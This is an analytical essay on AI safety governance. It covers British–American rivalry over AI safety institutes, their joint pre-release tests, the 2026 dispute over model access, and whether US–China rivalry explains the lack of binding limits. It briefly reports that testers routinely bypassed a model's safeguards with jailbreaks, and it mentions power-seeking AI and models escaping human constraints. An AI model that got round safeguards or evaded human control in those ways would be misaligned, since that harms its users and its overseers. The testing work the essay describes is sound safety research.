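In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told technology executives on 12 June that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. According to The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*, he was promoting Britain as a possible base for a global regulator. He pointed to £100 million for an expert taskforce, which he said was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research.

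By October Sunak had narrowed the bid from regulation to testing. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute" and said AI companies had given Britain "privileged access" that no other country had. He promised to share the institute's work with the world. *Downing Street to pitch AI Safety Institute at global summit* describes a body that would help other governments judge the national security risks of frontier models.

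Britain was in a weak position to compete for leadership. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that Sunak had sought Biden's backing before announcing the summit. Britain's AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the year before, less than a tenth of the American figure. The access Sunak was proud of also depended mainly on American companies, and no British law required them to provide it.

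### Four days in the autumn of 2023

On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed his executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to give the government the results of their safety tests for any model above the 10²⁶ threshold, but they did not need its permission to release a model. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, which would have shown Washington some of the computing power that Chinese companies rented.

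The administration called these "the most significant actions ever taken by any government" on AI safety, as quoted in Linklaters' *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*. Before the signing, Harris said that only America could "catalyse global action" on AI as it did, according to a Financial Times column reposted by Today in the Markets.

On 1 November, while ministers met at Bletchley, Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute and said American domestic policies should "serve as a model for global policy". At the summit, Raimondo (2023) said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* that the new institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency,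 and promised a formal partnership with Britain's institute.

Britain launched its own institute the next day. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* calls it a "global hub" and, again, the world's first. The institute was the existing taskforce renamed and had already been working for four months, whereas the American institute did not yet have a director.

Several observers thought the United States had upstaged Britain at the AI Safety Summit. Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive". IT Pro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* accused the Americans of using the event to promote a domestic agenda. In *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, Stickings (2023) described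 the American institute as an imitation of Sunak's move the week before.

A British official said that the United States had told Britain about its institute months earlier and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit, according to Bloomberg. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development". The Institute for Government, a London think tank, cites a Financial Times article whose headline denies that America was trying to "upstage" Britain. Both governments had reason to play down any quarrel, so their account is not decisive. If it is true, the Americans did not get the idea from Sunak's speech, and Sunak may even have hurried to announce his institute first.

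### Extreme risks and present harms

Sunak had warned of the small chance that humanity might lose control of AI completely. Harris accepted that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could threaten humanity, but argued that other harms felt existential too, such as an older person losing healthcare because of a faulty algorithm or a father being imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

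Britain and the United States differed mostly in emphasis. Sunak had included bias and misinformation in his institute's work, and Biden's order dealt with national security as well as discrimination. Despite the disagreement, governments named the worst dangers in the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions catastrophic harm alongside bias and privacy. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, recalls that some delegates urged others not to neglect present harms, and that few denied their importance.

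A longer list of harms can leave less time for each one. After the Seoul summit, CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that new topics had diluted the summits' focus on safety. But South Korea's president had added those topics, innovation and inclusivity, so the contest between Britain and the United States hardly explains their addition.

### One testing body or many

Britain wanted a hub that other governments would rely on, while the United States wanted its own institute. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* described the two institutes as complementary. The American institute would turn general guidance on AI risk into practical tests that federal agencies could use in their rules. The British one would do frontier research and share it widely.

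A single institute might have been cheaper and given companies one set of tests to prepare for. In April 2024 Politico reported that many companies had still not let the British institute test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg of Meta said many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. Having two institutes may therefore have delayed testing by some months, although companies may also have been using the lack of common rules as an excuse.

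The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding paper, contains perhaps the best argument against a single hub. It states that only governments can run national security tests, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". A tester needs to know a good deal about making a biological weapon to judge whether a model's advice would work. The United States was unlikely to leave all such testing of its companies' models to another government, even a close ally.

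The choice between one body and several made little difference to China. Britain had left China out of the talks on testing at Bletchley, so a British hub would probably have excluded it too. CSIS doubted that Britain could become an independent arbiter because its interests were so close to America's. If Beijing agreed, Chinese officials had little reason to care which country led.

### Who could see American models

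Access to models mattered more. Britain had only the companies' promises, while Biden's order gave the US government a legal right to their test results and did not require anyone to share them with Britain. Sunak's claim to privileged access was therefore out of date within four days, at least for information about the largest future models.

The contest between Britain and the United States did not narrow any commitment in 2023. Britain kept its voluntary access to companies' AI models, and both governments joined the same testing statement at Bletchley. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, both governments were left dependent on companies' cooperation. But American companies remained subject to American political pressure, and a president could ask them to stop helping Britain without needing a new law.

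### How they divided the work

The agreement that Raimondo had promised came on 1 April 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes intended to build a common approach to testing, share information on models' capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which was a cautious start because such a test doesn't require access to a company's secrets.

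The United States was home to most of the companies, but Britain's institute had more money and experience. The American institute had received only $10 million in March, against the £100 million that Britain had given its taskforce. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told TIME, in an interview reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute. She expected the two countries to drive "a network of institutes". Britain still wanted to lead, but to do so it needed a presence near the leading companies, and in May it announced an office in San Francisco. Donelan called this "British leadership in AI in action", according to NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco*.

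By August 2024 the American institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. That November the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release.

The model solved 32.5% of the American institute's public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's own apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, it solved 36%, against 29%. Having two institutes was useful here because their tests gave opposite results about which model was the better hacker. Both institutes also found that they could routinely get past the version of the safeguards they tested by using *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions.

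Anthropic let the British and American governments examine an unreleased model, and the governments compared their findings. This was deeper cooperation than anything China and the United States had agreed to. Concern about which country would gain more was a smaller obstacle between allies, and Britain had no company that could easily have used the results to overtake Anthropic.

### The network and its tests

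The idea of a wider network had support in China as well as the West. Closing a Bletchley roundtable, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences welcomed the idea that every country should have an institute and added, according to IT Pro, "We need to have an AI safety network". He spoke as the roundtable's chair, and it is unclear whether his government agreed.

Ten countries and the EU endorsed such a network at Seoul, in the Statement of Intent on AI safety science. When it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya had joined since Seoul, while Germany and Italy, which had endorsed the statement, were not separate founding members.

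China took no part in the Seoul leaders' session that led to the network, and it was not a member. It did not yet have an obvious institute to send, but some founding members also lacked one, and nobody is known to have asked China to create one.

The network's early joint exercises were mainly attempts to work out how to test:

| Exercise | What members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
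| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts about a text it had been given | Small differences in method could change the results |
| Early 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated grading still needed human checks |
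| July 2025 | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Mostly lessons about method, since tests of agents were still new |

Anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, could download the models in the first two exercises, and one of the ten languages was Mandarin. China could probably have joined those exercises without learning anything important about how American companies build their models. It might have learned how other governments design their tests, which could help a developer prepare a model to pass them, but the risk was small because general academic questions are much less sensitive than tests of weapons knowledge.

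The network also had little depth by Downs and colleagues' measure, because its members already wanted to get better at testing. The network did not require any of them to block a model that failed.

### New names and China's counterpart

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

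The American change took longer. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. In June the administration chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave the centre a more openly competitive role. The US Department of Commerce told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The centre would also look for hidden back doors in adversaries' AI systems.

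The NIST centre changed its name again in October 2026, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new term for AI in general. The centre remains the main government contact for companies that want their models tested. According to NIST, it is also consulting until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

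Harris's argument about present harms had thus largely disappeared from both institutes' work. The two governments now agreed more closely on what to test, and some of that testing, such as their joint assessment of Kimi K3, was aimed at China. A Chinese institute would have more reason to hesitate before joining a network whose American member was instructed to look for malicious Chinese software.

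In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's institute as its coordinator. A month earlier, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) had described the British institute as the only well-resourced one and noted that it led or helped lead many of the network's activities. Britain had come closer to Sunak's idea of a hub, though for testing methods rather than regulation.

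CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* counts China among the countries that have since set up their own institutes. The closest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented in Paris in February 2025. It brings together existing organisations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives foreign institutes a point of contact. Unlike Britain's institute, it is not a single government laboratory, and it has not joined the network. That makes it a less natural partner for joint tests, but still a possible one, since the EU also takes part through an office that does much more than test models.

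### The dispute over access in 2026

American officials had become more interested in testing by 2026. In May the American centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to Britain's approach.

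But as the United States built up its own testing, it became less willing to let Britain go first. On 25 September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain tested them, "because they're American companies". The same day, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had, for the second time in a month, not submitted a model to the British institute.

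This is the clearest case of the contest narrowing a commitment. At Bletchley, the two governments had planned to test models before release and share what they found, but now the White House was asking companies to withhold models from Britain. China had no obvious part in the request. Although the White House may have been worried about leaks of sensitive technology, the reason it gave was that the companies were American.

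The restriction ended when the administration dropped its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation, more than three years after Sunak offered Britain as its home. Two days later Britain renewed its partnership with Canada's institute, with plans to share information and explore coordinated tests (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Canada can contribute experts but can't give Britain access to OpenAI's models.

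In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but point out that it still cannot compel companies to share their models. The EU's AI Office has more power under the AI Act, which lets it demand information from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

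## How much of the shortfall rivalry explains

If rivalry between the United States and China is why governments did not agree to binding limits on frontier AI in 2023 and 2024, texts agreed without China should commit governments to more than texts agreed with it, because allies have less to fear from each other's gains. The difference should be greatest for commitments that would reveal information about a country's models or tests.

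A more demanding text agreed without China wouldn't establish how much of the shortfall rivalry explains. The groups that left China out were usually smaller and their members already worked together, which also makes it easier to agree on demanding terms. Comparing texts of a similar kind helps.

### Comparing like with like

| Kind of commitment | With China | Without China | What went further without China |
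|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by 27 or 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | A plan for shared risk thresholds, which governments had not adopted by the Paris summit |
| Work between two governments | US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | US–British testing partnership, April 2024 | Joint testing of an unreleased model |
| Company pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024, signed by Zhipu | White House pledge, July 2023, American companies only | Nothing: the pledge with a Chinese signatory was stronger |
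| General rules | Two UN resolutions, 2024 | G7 code, 2023, and Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | More specific dangers in the code, and a binding treaty that is not yet in force |

The second row is the best evidence for the rivalry explanation. In the spring of 2024, the Biden administration agreed to test models with Britain but ruled out technical collaboration with China. That August, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks, according to the Chinese account of their meeting reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #17*, but no second round took place before Biden left office.

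China also lacked an obvious body to do the testing. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) reported in August 2024 that the Chinese government had made no official statement about creating an AI safety institute, and that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. This would have slowed joint work even between friendly countries. But the lack of an institute can't be the main reason for the shortfall, because some founding members of the allied network had none either.

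The first row comes closest to a controlled comparison. The two groups of governments were about the same size, included rich and poor countries, and discussed the same dangers six months apart. Without China's signature, governments agreed only to propose thresholds, and they then adopted none. Even that small advance may have come more from six months of extra work than from China's absence.

The company pledges contradict the prediction. The general rules support it on paper, but the treaty excludes defence and most of the work of training a model. Leaving China out made it possible to share tests but did not produce a limit on frontier AI.

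The comparison would miss any indirect effect of rivalry. For example, the United States might be reluctant to bind its companies, even in an agreement with friendly countries, while Chinese companies remained free. This is plausible but very hard to refute, because weak agreements would count as evidence for it whether or not China had signed them. It needs other evidence, such as what governments did at home.

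### Sparing companies at home

Several governments with much less at stake in the contest with China were also reluctant to regulate. Sunak argued against rushing to do so in October 2023 because nobody yet understood AI well enough to write sensible laws. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy pressed the EU to replace binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. They wanted to protect young European developers, whose strongest competitors were American. Britain's next government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later British testers still had no power to demand access to models.

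California is a similar case. In September 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous.

The EU went ahead with its AI Act in 2024 despite the lobbying, which shows that a government could bind developers without waiting for China. Rivalry also did not stop the United States from introducing some limited regulation in 2023. Biden's executive order imposed reporting duties on American companies even though Chinese companies had no equivalent duty to anyone outside China.

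By 2025 the link between rivalry and opposition to regulation was explicit. Rendall and colleagues include the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. That argument is convenient for companies that would oppose regulation anyway, but by September 2026 it was no longer only the companies' argument. Catherine Thorbecke reported in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had agreed with a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "pace the frontier". Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Because the companies were asking for restraint, a wish to spare them explains less of the government's refusal, and rivalry probably explains more. However, this evidence is from 2026 and does not show how much rivalry mattered at Bletchley.

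Weak domestic law is a related explanation, since a government can't easily promise other countries something it has no power to order at home. When ministers met at Bletchley, Biden's order was two days old and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The Council of Europe treaty fits this explanation well, because the EU, the only party known to have ratified it, already had the AI Act to carry it out. China had binding rules earlier than most countries, but they were of little use as a common starting point. Sheehan explains that China's first regulations required security evaluations of algorithms to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights.

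Weak law is partly a result of the same reluctance, so the two explanations overlap. Neither depends much on China for the European cases.

### Divided scientists and poorer countries

Governments were also listening to scientists who disagreed with one another about the risks of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, which tries to gain influence or resources for itself, would emerge by 2043. The same year, Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes. She concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

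Chinese scientists were divided as well. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, called human-level AI a distant possibility. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety (Sheehan describes both positions). Since scientists in both countries disagreed, their disagreement can't explain why the United States tested models with Britain but refused to work with China. It does help explain the missing thresholds, because ministers would have had to agree on the point at which a risk becomes severe, and their advisers couldn't tell them where that point was.

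Scientific uncertainty isn't always a reason to delay. Some participants at Bletchley wanted governments to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, which would let them act before scientists agreed. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't explain why governments chose to wait.

Poorer countries had different priorities. Qing Yuan described them in November 2026 in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Citing the World Bank, Qing writes that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Many developing countries lack the computing power and local-language data to build a large model, so their governments have more reason to ask for computers and training than to negotiate limits on models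 they cannot build.

Poorer countries' priorities explain a good deal about the UN resolutions, which could hardly have passed by consensus without offering those countries something, but they explain little about other agreements. Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which addresses chemical weapons and systems that evade human control, so their priorities did not prevent them from taking up frontier risks. The G7 also made its code voluntary, even though no poor countries took part in writing it.

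### Did China share the concern?

Rivalry would explain much less of the shortfall if Chinese leaders had thought the dangers were remote. Their statements are hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan points out that party leaders had for years called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", apparently thinking mostly of national security and China's control over its own technology.

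The evidence of concern is clearest among scientists. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans, and warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". According to Sheehan, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI as of August 2024. In October 2023 Yao and Lan Xue (who chaired a government advisory committee on AI) co-wrote a paper with Western researchers that named human extinction as a possible outcome and asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the UN Security Council a similar warning, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection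 is not a fair sample of Chinese opinion.

These scientists' views may be a useful guide to policy because, according to Sheehan, academics in China sit on the government's advisory bodies, while company executives have less influence than in the United States. But most of the technical safety research he found came from universities, and leading Chinese companies published relatively little.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found less worry among the 1,028 students they questioned at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. This is weaker evidence of low concern than it may seem, because someone can expect AI to be good on balance and still want protection against a small chance of disaster.

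China's signature at Bletchley doesn't settle the question either. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and as Sheehan notes, Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, so they had reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the risks.

A domestic document is better evidence because foreign governments were not its main audience. In July 2024, after the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, the party leadership called for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The sentence appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, and a separate section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but he could not tell which ones. An official explainer mentioned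 jobs, privacy and international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for research into the safety and control of large general-purpose models.

China also supported joint assessments of AI risk that year, in a plan for cooperation with developing countries that *AI Safety in China #17* summarises. This suggests that Beijing did not object in principle to assessing risks with other governments, although working with developing countries is very different from working with the United States.

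Chinese concern about the dangers of AI in 2023 and 2024 was real, but recent and vague. It may have been too weak to make leaders seek a deep agreement, particularly when their advisers often repeated the party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Indifference is hard to distinguish from rivalry here, because an official who repeats that phrase may think AI is fairly safe, or may think it dangerous but consider falling behind the Americans worse.

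The concern has since become more visible. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association pivotal for frontier AI governance in China. One of the association's stated priorities in February 2025 was to set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Nine months earlier, at Seoul, the Chinese government had not signed a text that called for something very similar. The association doesn't speak for the government, but its priority makes it less likely that the government objected to thresholds themselves.

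The November 2026 *Qiushi* essay goes further than anything the party published in 2024. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a policy change, and Qing doesn't propose slowing down.

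Other Chinese officials emphasise different dangers. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear has good reason to control AI at home but less to gain from letting foreigners inspect its models.

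Amodei's proposal that month might have shown whether China cared enough to accept restraint, but he combined it with a request to weaken China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, but a government would have objected to those terms whether or not it feared AI. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright.

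### Paris and Delhi

The next two summits also test the rivalry explanation. If China were the main obstacle to agreement, it should have been the one to hold back.

In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. The statement set out general principles on access, trustworthiness, jobs and the environment, and China gave up nothing by signing it. China sent a vice premier to Paris, a much more senior figure than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley.

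The British government said the Paris summit statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. The American position was almost the reverse. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that many people speculated that the United States refused to sign partly because of the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a Times report that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

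US–China rivalry was evident at the summit, but it doesn't explain why France had turned a safety summit into one about investment. Vance warned other leaders against working with authoritarian regimes on AI, which many took to mean China, and DeepSeek had alarmed American developers with a strong new model weeks before. France, though, wanted to attract business, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes organisers who left discussion of the new international safety report to a back room, while companies' safety frameworks came up at hastily arranged events in hotels.

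At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and China again endorsed the same text, joining Britain and others among more than 80 countries that backed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits. It included voluntary initiatives on skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and access to AI resources, but no binding duties or limits on frontier models. Michael Kratsios of the White House said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and his government evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration.

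The Delhi declaration had nearly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration and committed them to even less on the most dangerous models. Rivals can agree to the same text when it requires nothing of them, as the United States and China did at the UN in 2024. The American refusal to sign in Paris and its signature in Delhi are both easier to explain by the administration's view of international regulation than by whether China took part.

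### If there had been no rivalry

If China had been as friendly to the United States in 2023 as Japan was, Chinese officials would probably have joined the testing partnership at Bletchley or the later network of institutes, and the two governments might have tested each other's models. Rivalry explains the absence of this kind of cooperation well. The Americans openly refused it, saying they needed to protect their technology, while accepting it with Britain. Qing also attributes the lack of progress on joint risk assessment and military AI to mistrust between the major powers, and blames export controls and exclusive clubs for that mistrust. Qing's account of who is at fault is partisan, but it covers the same kinds of cooperation.

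Without US–China rivalry, the texts would probably still have been voluntary. France, Germany and Italy would still have had young companies to protect, British ministers would have had no law to enforce, and scientists would have disagreed about where to set a threshold. Qing's essay lists slow negotiations, fragmented institutions and weak enforcement as problems separate from geopolitics. Rivalry is a poor explanation for these limits and for the change of subject in Paris.

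It is much harder to say whether the United States would have accepted binding rules for its own companies. Without a Chinese competitor, opponents of regulation would have lost one of their best arguments, but they had others, and Congress has often failed to regulate technology companies for reasons unrelated to China. It is also impossible to tell how much of China's caution came from suspicion of American motives and how much from a belief that the dangers were remote. An American offer to jointly test whether models could help someone build biological weapons, with no conditions on chips, would have helped to distinguish the two. Neither government made such an offer in 2023 or 2024.

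## Safety research that rivals can share

A joint American and Chinese test for biological weapons knowledge would have been a risky first project, because a good test contains some of the knowledge it is meant to detect. Other safety work reveals much less. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which subjects two rivals could study together without either regretting it.

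American and Chinese researchers already cooperate far more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Universities may check whether a foreign partner has military links or appears on a sanctions list, but these checks don't help much in deciding which parts of AI safety are sensitive.

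### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint work. It might advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which would bother a country that wanted those advances for itself. It might help the rival more than the country that shares its research, the familiar worry about relative gains. It might expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers need to know a power grid's weak points to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it. Finally, it might give a partner an opening to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in jointly written software.

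Safety work can advance the frontier through *capability spillover*, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual version, the second model predicts people's choices with the formula

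P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers, because they wanted AI systems to do what people intend. The method also made the systems much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. The people comparing answers can reward better computer code as easily as honesty, so a government that had shared the method with a rival for the sake of safety would also have helped the rival's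 companies build better products.

### Which subjects are safer

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety work against the four risks:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Checking a claim about a model does not improve it, but the work may reveal details of hardware, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
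| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Partners write down what they already know and need no access to each other's systems |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Tools for safety research have other uses, and building on national systems may reveal how those systems work |
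| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Good tests draw out a model's best performance, and tests for weapons knowledge require specialist secrets |

Verification is a good candidate for shared research because partners can limit their checks to facts that both have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty, which Russia and the United States both joined, similarly let members observe each other's territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, to make back doors harder to hide.

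Evaluations are riskier to share, partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers later built this into their models' default instructions, turning a testing technique into a product improvement. A developer that wanted to build a dangerous capability could also use a rival's test to measure its progress.

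The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not compare the benefits of working in each area. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding subjects for them. The ratings for infrastructure look generous for the United States and China. Shared testing software is fairly harmless, and Britain has already published its own. But a shared computing cluster, which Bucknall and colleagues also discuss, could give Chinese researchers access to chips that the United States has spent years trying to keep from them.

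Protocols are safe to share because everyone already knows what goes into them, but for the same reason they may have little depth. They can also be harmful. Bucknall and colleagues report that, in what they consider an exception, Chinese companies and officials pushed favourable technical standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and China then enforced them on foreign companies.

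In the earlier testing example, the leader preferred a declaration once *w*, its concern about its rival's gains, exceeded 4/3. If the rival learned something worth only 1 instead of 6 from joint work, the leader would prefer the work until *w* reached 8. That assumes the safety benefit stays at 10, which is optimistic for shared definitions. Research on verification is more promising, since better ways of checking promises could make a deeper agreement possible later.

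### A weapons test and an incident form

Suppose the United States and China were considering a shared form for reporting AI incidents and a shared test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon.

Neither the test nor the form would do much to advance frontier AI. The test would measure a model without improving it, although a developer could misuse the questions as training material, and the form would contain no technology.

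The test could help one side more than the other. If American testers were better at drawing information out of a model, their Chinese colleagues would learn their methods and could apply them to other subjects. The form would record the date, the type of system, the harm and whether the danger had passed, none of which would help anyone build a better model.

The projects differ most in the secrets they might expose. The questions in the weapons test would show which steps American experts consider hardest, and the testers would need the correct answers to mark the test. An incident form might expose secrets only once it is filled in. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network through an unrepaired flaw, a detailed report would show readers how to repeat the attack. The two governments would therefore have to agree on what to leave out and who could read the reports.

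Joint testing might give one side access to the other's unreleased models, which it could try to copy or tamper with. A government could misuse an incident-reporting form by concealing an incident or inventing one, which would undermine trust in the reporting system but would not damage anyone's model.

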